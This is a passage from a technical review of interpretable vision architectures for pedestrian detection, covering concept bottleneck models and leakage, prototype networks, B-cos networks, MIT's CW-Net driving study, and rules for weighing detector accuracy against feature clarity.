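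IIS may suit an engineer who plans to add a concept-based classifier to an existing backbone, since it measures roughly what such a classifier would lose. Its results don't conflict with the MIS results or with Colin and colleagues' finding of no significant correlation, because MIS and their tests don't measure how much class information a set of concepts retains.

### Testing the scoring model first

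Cosine similarities from different foundation models are not on the same scale. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that the MonoSemanticity score depends strongly on the model used to compare the images, and that more anisotropic models inflate it. An anisotropic model's embeddings fall within a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated images have high cosine similarity.

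Specialised images can cause the same problem in a model that works well on ordinary photos. To a model trained mostly on colour photos, all infrared frames may look much alike, as may all chest X-rays. Suppose random crops from an infrared camera have a clarity of 0.70, and crops that all show legs have 0.78. A backbone with a clarity of 0.74 then looks very good but is only halfway between random and clear:

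(0.74 − 0.70) / (0.78 − 0.70) = 0.5

On colour photos, random crops might score 0.10 and legs 0.60, and a clarity of 0.35 would then mean the same. An engineer can measure both reference values with a few hundred labelled crops from the actual camera. If the two values are almost equal, the model can't rank backbones on these images.

The labelled crops should also include mixtures of things that must not be confused, such as legs and lamp posts, or benign moles and melanomas. A set that is half legs and half lamp posts should score clearly lower than a set of legs, because otherwise a unit that responds to both would be rated as clear. For scans, radiologists could do the odd-one-out task on the same sets as the model, to show whether the model misses differences that matter to them.

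Where a foundation model made for the field exists, it is the obvious remedy. Dreyer and colleagues used WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, to examine a VGG-16 that detects melanoma. They found units for rulers, plasters and reddened skin, none of which should influence the diagnosis. But removing 40 of the 512 units in the last feature layer made the network only slightly less sensitive to these things, and a red tint still lowered its accuracy on other lesions by over 20%. The network must have kept some of this information in units the search had missed or that looked harmless. Retraining on images with artificial rulers, plasters and tints worked much better.

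The scoring model should also differ from the candidates. If DINOv2 is on the shortlist, using it to score the features could bias the scores in its favour, because images that activate the same DINOv2 feature tend to have similar DINOv2 embeddings. Repeating the ranking with two or three unrelated models takes little compute, and a candidate's lead shouldn't influence the choice if it depends on a single scoring model.

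*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* proposes a score that needs no separate model because it uses the autoencoder's own activations. For each example, Foote multiplies each input to a unit by the matching weight, which gives a vector describing what the unit responded to. Foote then compares these vectors across examples. Foote tested this on a language model, but the calculation also works for vision networks. Such scores avoid the gaps in a separate model's training but are still affected by gaps in the backbone's. If a backbone represents legs and lamp posts in nearly the same way, a unit that responds to both will appear to respond to a single concept.

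## Architectures that decide through readable concepts

An engineer can choose an architecture that bases part of every decision on something people can read, instead of scoring the features of an ordinary network. A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts, a prototype network uses similarity to learned examples, and a B-cos network uses weights that training aligns with the image. All three work with ordinary backbones, which allows matched comparisons of accuracy.

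### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The first, g, turns an image x into a list of concept scores between 0 and 1. The second, h, predicts the label from these scores and receives nothing else about the image:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = h(ĉ)

Usually h is a single linear layer, so anyone can check its arithmetic. Suppose g gives the half-hidden pedestrian 0.9 for "leg", 0.2 for "head" and 0.1 for "wheel", and h has weights of 3, 3 and −2 and an offset of −2. The total is 2.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 2 = 1.1, which a sigmoid turns into a 75% probability of "pedestrian". The engineer can see that the decision depends mainly on the leg. If she notices that the head is visible, she can set its score to 1, and the probability rises to 97%. Researchers call such a correction an intervention.

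Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained both parts together with a joint loss:

loss = L(h(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

L penalises a wrong label, Lⱼ penalises a wrong score for concept j (whose true value is cⱼ), and λ sets the balance between the two penalties. With λ = 0, nothing in training pushes the scores to match the named concepts. Koh and colleagues also trained the parts separately, training h on the true concept labels.

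The researchers tested the design on photos of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The jointly trained CBM misclassified 19.9% of the test images, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network with the same Inception-v3 backbone. When the CBM's parts were trained separately, the error was 24.0%. On knee X-rays, the jointly trained CBM graded arthritis slightly more accurately than the ordinary network. In another test, the researchers trained the models on photos in which each bird species had its own kind of background, then swapped the backgrounds in the test photos. The ordinary network misclassified about 63% of these and the CBMs about 48%. A bottleneck can therefore reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut such as the zebra crossing, though these CBMs still lost much of their accuracy.

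The main cost is labelling. A company that builds pedestrian detectors would have to pay people to mark legs, heads and arms in its training images, or generate images that are already marked. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues avoided this in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) by having a language model propose the concepts and CLIP score them. Their CBM reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the ResNet-50 it was based on. A year later, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features as the concepts in *Discover-then-Name* and named them with CLIP. Their CBM was only 0.4 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary linear classifier on the features of CLIP's ResNet-50, and 0.7 points less accurate on those of its ViT-B/16.

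The shrinking accuracy gap doesn't prove that the models' decisions rely on the named concepts. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) showed in *VLG-CBM* that a bottleneck made of random concepts can be accurate if it has enough of them. The Inherent Interpretability Score has the same weakness. Limiting how many concepts each decision may use helps, as does checking the concept scores against labels. The CBM Clarity metric combines such checks with task accuracy.

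### How a concept can carry something else

A strict bottleneck can't separate two classes with the same concept values. For example, a CBM whose only concept is "leg" can't distinguish pedestrians from posters of people walking, because legs are visible in both.

| Image | True value for "leg" | Score from g | Score rounded | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | pedestrian |
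| Poster | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | no pedestrian |

Both scores correctly indicate a leg. But if h uses a threshold of 0.94, it gets both labels right, because g has encoded "poster" in the small difference between the scores. This is leakage, in which task information passes through the bottleneck by means other than the concept's stated meaning. Anyone who reads "leg: 0.91, no pedestrian" will misunderstand the decision.

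This arrangement lowers the joint loss. If g gave both images a score of 1, the concept loss would be zero, but h could not distinguish them and the average task loss would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The leaky scores have an average concept loss of 0.06, and the task loss is close to zero when h has a steep threshold. With λ = 1, leaking reduces the total from 0.69 to less than 0.07. Increasing λ raises the penalty for leakage, but g can then move the two scores closer together while h makes its threshold steeper.

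Leakage also makes interventions unreliable. If an engineer looks at the poster, confirms that it shows legs and sets the score to 1, the CBM will switch to the wrong label, "pedestrian", even though the concept score is correct. Rounding the scores before they reach h prevents this, but accuracy then falls to 50%, the highest possible here with "leg" alone. It is better to add a concept that separates the two cases, such as "flat surface". With many concepts, rounding also doesn't fully prevent leakage, because the pattern of g's errors can still encode information.

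In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) developed two measures of leakage, one for task information and one for information that passes between concepts. The measures predicted well how a model would behave under interventions. The researchers found that concept embedding models, a popular variant that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score, leaked substantially at every setting they tried. The extra capacity makes these models accurate, but it also lets the vectors carry unlabelled information.

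A concept score can mislead even without leakage into h, because g may compute it from the wrong part of the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined which pixels affected each concept and found that they often had no sensible connection with the concept's name. The bird labels may encourage this. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept values by majority vote, so a bird whose wing is behind a branch still has the label "black wing". A network can match such labels by recognising the species first and then inferring the concepts from it, in which case the concepts would not explain how it recognised the species. In a street scene, the network could similarly report "leg" because it has already recognised a pedestrian, and the score would then not be evidence that it can find a person from her legs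 alone.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network doesn't need names for its concepts. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It learns a set of vectors, the prototypes, and compares them with the backbone's last feature grid:

1. At each grid position, calculate the distance d between the feature vector z and a prototype p.
2. Turn the distance into a similarity, s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a very small number. The similarity is high when d is close to 0 and approaches 0 as d grows.
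3. Keep the highest similarity anywhere in the grid.
4. Add up these values, with one learned weight per prototype and class, to get the class scores.

During training, ProtoPNet uses one extra loss term to pull each image's features towards a prototype of its own class, and another to push them away from the prototypes of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image. An engineer can therefore display the original patch and read the decision as "this part of the image looks like that part of a training image".

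On the bird photos, prototypes raised accuracy from 75.1% to 78.0% with a VGG-19 backbone but lowered it from 81.5% to 78.0% with a ResNet-152. Of the four other backbones that Chen and colleagues tested, VGG-16 also gained accuracy, and the remaining three lost between 0.3 and 3.1 points. Prototypes seem to improve weak backbones and worsen strong ones, although six backbones on one dataset are too few to be sure.

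ProtoPNet needs only class labels. It uses ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird classes, and inspecting them is a much greater burden for people than the extra distance calculations are for a computer. The design also restricts what the network can express. Since it keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype, the class score doesn't depend on where the matching parts are relative to each other, such as whether the head is above the legs or on the other side of the picture.

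### A prototype detector for a safety argument

In *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021) adapted prototypes to pedestrian detection. They wanted to apply DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, under which developers break each high-level requirement into smaller ones and trace these to the source code and back. This is hard to do with an ordinary detector, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned weights that don't correspond to any requirement.

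Their detector builds on CSP, which predicts each pedestrian's centre and apparent height. A ResNet-50 produces a grid of 256-number vectors, and the detector measures how far each vector is from one or four prototypes of a "pedestrian centre". The similarity at distance d is log((d + 1)/(d + 0.0001)), so a distance of 0.1 gives 2.4 and a distance of 1 gives 0.7. A normalisation layer and a weighted sum turn the similarities into a confidence. A separate layer predicts the height from the same vector, and the box's width is 0.41 times its height.

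Feifel and colleagues derived six narrower requirements from the requirement that the feature space be interpretable. One is that the threshold for accepting a detection must come from statistics of the training data. A matrix links each of the six to the learned layers and pieces of code responsible for it, but doesn't cover anything before the feature space, including the whole ResNet-50. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing safety argument would also need tests with measurable results for each requirement.

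The accuracy comparison used CityPersons, a set of street photos. Log-average miss rate, the measure used, is the average share of pedestrians missed across settings that allow different numbers of false alarms per image, so lower is better.

| Detector | Mostly visible, over 50 pixels high | Heavily hidden | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP as published | 11.00% | 49.30% | 16.00% |
| Simplified CSP | 14.90% | 53.85% | 21.18% |
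| One prototype | 14.72% | 52.31% | 19.82% |
| Four prototypes | 13.78% | 49.18% | 20.68% |

The prototype versions are most fairly compared with the simplified CSP, which lacks the same two refinements. Against it, adding prototypes did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it slightly. (The paper's text gives the simplified version a miss rate of 15.52%, which would make the improvement larger.) However, a company could also use the published CSP, which missed fewer pedestrians than either prototype version in the main category. These results don't show whether adding prototypes to the published CSP would help or hurt.

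In his dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) repeated the comparison with a stronger baseline. When only boxes around nothing counted as false alarms, prototypes lowered the miss rate for clearly visible pedestrians near the car from 1.16% to 0.16%, but the rate for those further away rose from 3.07% to 3.66%. The test set contains 416 clearly visible pedestrians near the car, so one percentage point is about four people. The baseline's own miss rate for this group had fallen from 2.61% to 1.16% when Feifel retrained it and used the new measure to evaluate it during training, a larger change than the one he attributes to the prototypes.

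The dissertation also shows how little a prototype may explain. Feifel displays the five pedestrians closest to each of the four prototypes and finds the prototypes hard to tell apart. His plots of distances to the prototypes separate pedestrians from background clearly, but nearly all the distances lie between about 2.42 and 2.44, so a pedestrian is less than 1% closer to the prototype than a patch of road is. That difference is enough for a classifier, but it is weak support for the explanation "this looks like the prototype". The training loss in the 2021 paper may contribute to the problem, because it pulls every pedestrian towards all the prototypes and does little to make the prototypes specialise.

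Feifel replaced the prototypes with vectors for head, torso, arm and leg. This needs body-part labels, so he trained on synthetic street images that come with them. This change had almost no effect on accuracy. Compared with a detector that outlines body parts in the ordinary way, the miss rate for nearby pedestrians fell from 2.71% to 2.44% with one backbone and rose from 3.24% to 3.38% with another. The body parts did form much tighter clusters in the feature space, and one measure of cluster quality, which runs from −1 to 1, rose from −0.03 to 0.91.

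The clusters seem to have helped the detector handle the change from synthetic to real images. After training only on synthetic images, the concept-based detector missed 9.98% of nearby pedestrians in real photos, against 11.74% for the ordinary version. Its body-part outlines were also more accurate, with a mean IoU of 60.1% against 47.9%. Further training on unlabelled real photos reduced the miss rate to 3.09%. An ordinary detector trained on labelled real photos missed only 0.24%, so synthetic labels are cheap but a poor substitute for real ones. Feifel also describes the body-part outlines as an auxiliary output alongside the bounding box, so a clean "leg" cluster doesn't prove that the box depends on legs.

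### B-cos networks

B-cos networks change every layer instead of adding a readable stage near the end. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) introduced them in *B-cos Networks*. An ordinary unit computes the weighted sum w · x. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine between weights and input:

B-cos(x) = |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹ (ŵ · x)

With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. With a larger B, the unit responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights. For example, if ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), an identical input gives an output of 1 for any B. The input (1, 0) has the same length but a cosine of 0.6 with ŵ, so the output is 0.6 for B = 1 and 0.36 for B = 2. To raise the score of the correct class, training has to align the weights with patterns that occur in images of that class.

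For a given image, the cosine factor is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix whose entries depend on that input. B-cos networks leave out ReLU and offsets, which would break this pattern. The matrices of all L layers can then be multiplied together into a single one:

y = W_L(x) ⋯ W₂(x) W₁(x) x = W(x) x

The score of a class is exactly the sum of the input values, each multiplied by its weight in W(x). Suppose B = 2, the input is (0.6, 0.8), the first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the single output unit also has weights (0.6, 0.8). The first layer's outputs are 0.36 and 1. The cosine at the output unit is 0.956, so its output is 0.956 × (0.6 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.971. Multiplying the matrices gives the summary weights (0.803, 0.612). The two input values therefore contribute 0.803 × 0.6 = 0.482 and 0.612 × 0.8 = 0.489, which add up to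 the output of 0.971.

Because of the alignment, the summary weights tend to look like the object in the picture when displayed as an image. That makes them clearer than most heatmaps, which only approximate the network's calculation. However, W(x) holds for only one image. If the pedestrian's shoe disappears, the cosines change too, so the new score is not the old one minus the shoe's contribution. The summary shows which pixels counted and in what colours but, like a heatmap, doesn't name a concept.

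B-cos networks lose little accuracy on some backbones. In a 2023 extension of the method to more CNNs and to vision transformers, Böhle, Singh and colleagues report an ImageNet accuracy of about 75.9% for a B-cos ResNet-50, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary version. For ResNet-152, the figures are about 76.5% and 78.3%. B-cos networks need no extra labels, but they do need extra calculations for the cosines. They also need six input channels instead of three, because a black pixel has the value 0 in all three colours and could otherwise contribute nothing. A larger drawback used to be that engineers couldn't start from existing weights. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) largely removed it in *B-cosification* by changing the layers of trained networks, including CLIP, and then fine-tuning them.

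### Whether people understand the explanations

A model designed to be readable can still mislead people. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested two prototype networks and two heatmap-type methods on nearly a thousand people. Participants tended to believe a prediction once they saw an explanation for it, even when the prediction was wrong, and the explanations didn't help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones. For a safety engineer, explanations that increase trust in wrong predictions are worse than no explanations. The prototype networks' similarity scores for image regions also often didn't match participants' own judgments.

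The disagreement arises because a backbone can place two patches close together for reasons people can't see. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* When they added faint noise to bird photos, ProtoPNet matched a prototype to an unrelated part of the picture. Ordinary JPEG compression also changed the similarities. Feifel's four indistinguishable prototypes are a milder case of the same problem, although he judged them himself rather than running a study with participants.

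Named concepts avoid some of this because people at least know the words, but a model can have too many of them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* that explanations with more than about 32 concepts were much less useful to people. The bird CBM has 112, and the CBMs that come closest to ordinary accuracy on ImageNet have thousands. Sparse decision layers help because each prediction uses only a few concepts, but someone who has to approve the whole model must still check the entire list.

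### Rudin's case against black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, who also worked on ProtoPNet, made the best-known argument for such designs in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her first point is that if an explanation added to a finished model always matched the model, the explanation could replace it. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable themselves.

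Rudin argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as complex ones, contrary to the common view. When the inputs are already meaningful, as in a table of a patient's age and test results, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. She also argues on theoretical grounds that many datasets allow a large number of different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough set of them probably includes an interpretable one. Interpretable models also help developers find and correct errors in the data, which can raise accuracy. One of her examples is a rule with a few conditions on age, sex and past offences that predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use.

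She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require companies that sell black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable methods were.

The image results partly support Rudin. In matched comparisons, the effect of interpretability on accuracy ranges from a gain of almost three points to a loss of about four, so it is wrong to believe that a large loss is unavoidable. The results for *OPAL*'s interpretable classifiers also support this conclusion. Feifel explicitly agrees with Rudin, based on his body-part detector.

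However, the label-free CBM loses four points on ImageNet, which means about a sixth more errors. The ProtoPNet and B-cos results both suggest that the loss in accuracy may be larger for stronger backbones, which are the ones an engineer would want. A matched comparison also leaves out the strongest competitor. The CSP example shows that a prototype detector can beat its own baseline and still lose to the best ordinary detector, and under Rudin's rule the engineer could then choose the ordinary one.

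A greater difficulty is that none of the image designs is interpretable in the way a short rule about age and past offences is. Rudin's strongest examples use inputs that people understand, unlike pixels. ProtoPNet, CBMs and Feifel's detectors all add a readable last stage but leave the backbone as opaque as before. B-cos networks summarise the whole calculation exactly, but not in terms of concepts. The designs that lose the least accuracy also tend to leave the most room for unlabelled information, as CBMs with thousands of concepts do.

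Her weaker proposal holds up well against these objections. Training an interpretable version of the chosen backbone takes few resources compared with the rest of a safety programme, and it lets the engineer measure the trade-off on the actual task instead of relying on a general belief about it. If the difference in accuracy is within the variation between training runs, the engineer loses no measurable accuracy by choosing the interpretable version. The engineer should still test the concepts for leakage before citing them in a safety case.

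### CW-Net and the cyclist

The most realistic test so far of a concept bottleneck in driving comes from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) described the concept-wrapper network (CW-Net) in a preprint, and *Nature* published the study in September 2026 as *Explainable Deep Learning Improves Human Mental Models of Self-Driving Cars*. CW-Net explains a motion planner, the network that chooses the car's path, rather than a perception backbone. The study shows what people can do with a bottleneck in a moving car, but engineers can't use it to determine whether a CNN or a transformer has clearer features for pedestrians.

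According to MIT's own news release, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert CW-Net into the middle of an existing planner. CW-Net turns the planner's internal features into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and the final part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose a path. Training had two aims, similar to the joint loss of a CBM: predicting the labelled concepts in 130 million driving scenes and imitating the original planner's decisions. The car displays the concepts to the person behind the wheel in real time.

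Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports a difference in driving performance of less than 1% in a benchmark against leading planning algorithms. He works for Motional and is one of the study's senior authors. The planner was an earlier, experimental version with notable gaps, so a bottleneck might reduce a better planner's performance more.

On a private test track, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers had removed it. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", which helped explain the planner's behaviour even though no vehicle was there. Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* recounts another case, in which the car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up area while "close to another vehicle" was active. When the driver changed the car's position relative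 to the parked vehicles, the activation dropped and the car drove on. In the preprint, however, this case involved a variant of CW-Net whose concepts don't drive the decision, so the explanation is supported by the driver's manoeuvre and not by the architecture.

The third case matters most for safety. The car always stopped for a cyclist, so the driver reasonably assumed that the planner took the cyclist into account. But the bicycle concept stayed almost inactive, and after seeing this on the display, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist. A later analysis found that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency system had braked the car. Every run would have passed a test that recorded only whether the car stopped.

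MIT News reports that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the vehicle detected the cyclist correctly but the experimental planner didn't base its decisions on that detection. Both accounts can be true if "the model" means only the planner. The fault would then lie after perception, and no measurement of the camera's backbone could have revealed it.

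The inactive bicycle concept was weaker evidence than it appears. In the validation results of Kenny and colleagues' preprint, the concept has an F1 score of 0.00, which means that it never correctly flagged a bicycle. It would probably have stayed inactive whether or not the planner had registered the cyclist. The planner's features may have contained no information about bicycles, in which case the score was a warning about the planner, or CW-Net may have failed to learn the concept from features that did contain it. Only the analysis of the planned path could distinguish between these explanations, and it confirmed the suspicion. An engineer should therefore check how reliably a concept activates before drawing conclusions from its inactivity.

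The researchers also tested whether the explanations help people without special training. In online studies using real driving situations from Las Vegas, participants predicted the car's behaviour significantly better when they saw the concepts. The preprint's online study had 120 participants. According to Centrum.cz, both experts and laypeople watched recordings with different amounts of information, and the explanations helped most when the car's behaviour contradicted people's first guess. This result is better than that of the prototype networks in HIVE, though the tasks differ. Predicting whether a car will stop is closer to a safety driver's work than judging a bird photo.

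Predicting behaviour in a study is easier than intervening in time on the road. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and the researchers warn that a display in a production car must not distract the driver. For now, the explanations seem most useful to engineers and test drivers, who can stop, repeat a situation and change one thing at a time.

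Tomov's statement that a concept triggered the braking whenever the car brakes is true of the version in which the planner's last part uses the concepts, as long as the emergency system hasn't intervened. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" can carry other information, just as "leg" carried information about "poster", so the name may not fully explain the braking. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a similar wrapper, CCW-Net, whose training includes criteria for the necessity, sufficiency and independence of concepts. Each criterion compares the decision before and after a change to one concept's representation. The paper's claims cover only the effect of concepts on outputs within the wrapper, not the effect of the scene itself. To find out whether the car brakes for cyclists, an engineer would still have to put a cyclist on the track and record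 the planner's path separately from the emergency brake.

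## Combining accuracy and clarity into a choice

An engineer who has measured the accuracy and clarity of several detectors still needs a rule for choosing between them, because the most accurate is often not the clearest. Different rules can lead to different choices from the same scores, so it is best to settle on a rule before looking at the scores.

### Four rules and four detectors

Suppose a company is choosing among four detectors with the following invented figures. All four produce each result within 70 milliseconds, the limit for the car's planning software.

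| Detector | Missed pedestrians | Clarity | Latency | Weighted sum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.40 | 40 ms | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| B | 3% | 0.55 | 60 ms | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| C | 6% | 0.80 | 50 ms | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| D | 7% | 0.50 | 65 ms | 0.08 | 0.65 |

A candidate is on the Pareto front if no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. D drops out because C misses fewer pedestrians, is clearer and is faster. B isn't the best on any measure, but it stays because it is clearer than A and misses fewer pedestrians than C. The engineer doesn't have to decide how much weight to give clarity, but still has three detectors to choose from. *Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov Deterioration Hazard Models* (2026), a study of bridge inspection data, leaves this trade-off to the practitioner because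 a combined score would need an arbitrary weight. The front also leaves out any quality that nobody measured. *BlurDriving* (2026), a virtual-reality study of drivers, warns that settings on the front may not improve driving safety if the measures capture only part of it.

For the weighted sum, the engineer rescales each measure so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages the three. A wins with equal weights. But these weights make a cut in latency from 65 to 40 ms worth as much as a cut in missed pedestrians from 7% to 2%, which few safety engineers would accept. The result also depends on the other candidates. If the company adds a detector that misses 22% of pedestrians and is otherwise unremarkable, the differences in missed pedestrians between the original four shrink on the new scale. C then scores 0.80 and overtakes A, which stays at 0.67.

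Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, avoid this problem in a ranking of 326 image classifiers. They express each of nine qualities, such as accuracy, robustness and calibration, as a distance from the average model in standard deviations:

score = Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the model's result for quality i and wᵢ is the weight, which the user must choose. The mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ come from the whole collection and stay fixed, so adding a candidate doesn't change the order of the others. Hesse and colleagues left out explainability because measuring it depends on explanation methods that may vary across backbones. To include clarity, an engineer could take the mean and standard deviation from the published MIS results for 835 models, if she scores her own candidates the same way.

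The engineer can instead set a floor on accuracy, rejecting every detector that misses more than, say, 3% of pedestrians, and then pick the clearest of the rest, which is B. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls a collection of almost equally accurate models a Rashomon set and recommends choosing among them for other desirable properties. The choice depends heavily on the limit, since at 6% C would also qualify and the engineer would pick it over B. The limit should therefore come from the safety requirements.

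The minimum accuracy requirement should also cover corrupted images. When Hesse and colleagues compared B-cos networks with their ordinary counterparts, average accuracy fell only from 77% to 75%. On images with corruptions such as changed contrast, however, the ordinary networks kept 58% of their normal accuracy and the B-cos networks only 26%. Testing on clean images alone would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

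The harmonic mean of the detection rate d and the clarity c is 2dc/(d + c). It penalises imbalance because it lies closer to the lower value than an ordinary average does. C has the highest score by a wide margin, although it misses twice as many pedestrians as B, because the difference between their detection rates of 94% and 97% has little effect on the score. C, with a clarity of 0.80, could miss 37% of pedestrians and still score higher than B.

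### The same choice with error bars

Suppose each clarity score has a 95% margin of error of ±0.15. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference between two detectors' scores is √(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21.

| Rule | Choice from the plain figures | Choice with error bars |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto front | A, B or C | A or C, and possibly B |
| Weighted sum | A | A or C |
| At most 3% missed, then clearest | B | A or B |
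| Harmonic mean | C | C |

B leads A in clarity by 0.15, but the true difference could be between −0.06 and 0.36. If B isn't clearer than A, it has no advantage over A and is no longer on the front. Under the floor rule, the sensible fallback is A, which misses fewer pedestrians and is faster. The weighted sum can't separate A from C, because A's lead is 0.07 with a margin of error of 0.18. Only the harmonic mean gives a single answer (C leads B by 0.16, with a margin of 0.15), but it does so by giving almost no weight to missed pedestrians.

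Some engineers choose the "knee" of a Pareto front, the point beyond which a small gain on one measure requires a large loss on the other. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) warns that automatic methods for finding the knee can be sensitive to sampling noise, and selects it by hand instead.

The miss rates are uncertain too. If the test contained 1,000 independent pedestrians, A missed 20 and B missed 30. The 95% upper bounds on their true miss rates are then about 2.9% and 4.1%, so only A meets the 3% limit with 95% confidence. A limit used to support a safety case should apply to the upper bound.

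### The CBM Clarity metric

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a harmonic mean for concept bottleneck models. It has three components, each between 0 and 1:

CBM Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

A concept counts as active in an image if its activation reaches a threshold. Sparsity S is the share of concepts that are inactive, averaged over images. Precision P is the share of active concepts that human annotators marked as present. An image with no active concepts gets a precision of 0. Accuracy A is the share of images that the model classifies correctly using only the active concepts. Panousis and Marcos use the threshold that gives the highest CBM Clarity.

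They tested the metric on two datasets with concept labels for individual images. CUB, the bird photos that Koh and colleagues used, has 312 attributes here, and SUN has photos of 700 types of scene, with 102 attributes. All models used image features from CLIP, with either a ViT-B/16 or the larger ViT-L/14 backbone. Some took their concept scores from CLIP's comparison of image and text, and others from a linear predictor trained on the concept labels. CLIP's comparison did little better than chance on the bird attributes. With ViT-L/14, it scored 0.565 at ranking images with an attribute above images without it, where 0.5 is chance, and the linear predictor scored 0.859.

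Another learned layer then switched concepts on or off for each image. Panousis and Marcos trained it in three ways: with a penalty on the size of the activations (ℓ1), an approximate penalty on the number of nonzero activations (ℓ0), and on-off probabilities that training pushes towards zero (Bernoulli). The table gives the results for ViT-L/14.

| Concept scores and sparsity method | CUB accuracy | CUB sparsity | CUB precision | CUB Clarity | SUN accuracy | SUN Clarity |
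|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ℓ1 | 68.8% | 0.974 | 0.175 | 0.37 | 60.2% | 0.32 |
| CLIP, ℓ0 | 83.2% | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 | 65.1% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, Bernoulli | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.182 | 0.38 | 62.0% | 0.28 |
| Predictor, ℓ1 | 77.3% | 0.941 | 0.474 | 0.67 | 57.3% | 0.41 |
| Predictor, ℓ0 | 80.0% | 0.843 | 0.339 | 0.56 | 59.7% | 0.45 |
| Predictor, Bernoulli | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 | 56.4% | 0.51 |

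On both datasets, the most accurate model has the lowest CBM Clarity. For the CUB model with CLIP scores and ℓ0, the formula gives

3 / (1/0.832 + 1/0.837 + 1/0.153) = 3 / (1.202 + 1.195 + 6.536) = 0.34

which the paper's table prints as 0.33. For the model with the predictor and Bernoulli, it gives

3 / (1/0.775 + 1/0.966 + 1/0.538) = 3 / (1.290 + 1.035 + 1.859) = 0.72

For a typical bird, the ℓ0 model switches on about 51 of the 312 attributes, of which about 8 are correct. The Bernoulli model switches on about 11, of which about 6 are correct.

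Both models use the same backbone, so architecture can't explain this gap. They differ in the sparsity method and in whether training included concept labels. Comparing the two Bernoulli rows isolates the effect of the labels, which raise CBM Clarity on CUB from 0.38 to 0.72. With labels, accuracy rises slightly on CUB but falls from 62.0% to 56.4% on SUN.

The backbone has a much smaller effect. Replacing ViT-B/16 with ViT-L/14 in the best CUB model raises CBM Clarity from 0.69 to 0.72. About three quarters of this increase comes from better accuracy, since precision rises only from 0.527 to 0.538. An engineer who compares backbones by both CBM Clarity and accuracy would therefore count some of the accuracy gain twice.

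Panousis and Marcos also compared their models with other CBMs on CUB, using the dataset's attributes as concepts. The label-free design scored 0.35 on CBM Clarity, though they acknowledge it was designed for much larger sets of concepts. They report 0.6345 for a standard CBM with a trained predictor and a simple threshold, against 0.717 for their best model, but 0.6345 is the harmonic mean of accuracy (61.69%) and precision (0.6531) alone. The full formula also includes sparsity (0.9359) and gives 0.711. The remaining lead of 0.006 is probably too small to be meaningful, since the standard deviation of CBM Clarity was about 0.01 in five repeated runs of one CLIP-based model.

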